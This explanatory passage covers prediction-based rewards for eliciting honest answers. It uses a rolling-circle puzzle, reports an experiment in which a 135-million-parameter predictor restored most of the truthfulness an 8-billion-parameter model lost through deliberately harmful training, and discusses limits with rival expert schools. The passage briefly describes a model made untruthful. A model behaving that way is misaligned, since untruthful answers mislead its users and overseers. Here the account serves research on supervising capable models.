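Slides by Qiu, Carroll and Allen illustrate the idea with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn? Most people say three, but the answer is four. Someone who knows this can often guess that others will say three, while someone who says three is unlikely to predict that others will say four. The better-informed person is therefore better at predicting other people's answers.

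In one experiment, this kind of reward restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through deliberately harmful training, even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters. This result is encouraging for supervising models more capable than their overseers.

When experts belong to rival schools, however, an American cardiologist who knows the European guideline can predict a European colleague's answer, and the colleague can predict the American's, though neither is better informed. The method could at most get each cardiologist to give an honest opinion, because its mathematical guarantee is that participants do best by reporting what they believe, whether or not it is true. Even that guarantee holds only if participants share the same background expectations, or come from a large and varied group whose expectations don't differ too much.

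As in testing, a developer can avoid choosing between the guidelines by naming the guideline and its year in each question. A model trained on questions about both can learn each threshold without treating the other as an error, and the developer can catch slips by checking that the model's answers are consistent within each guideline. This is harder with the psychiatrists, who have no published rule to name. The developer would have to write down each standard, ask the psychiatrists to confirm it, and check it against how they score new replies.
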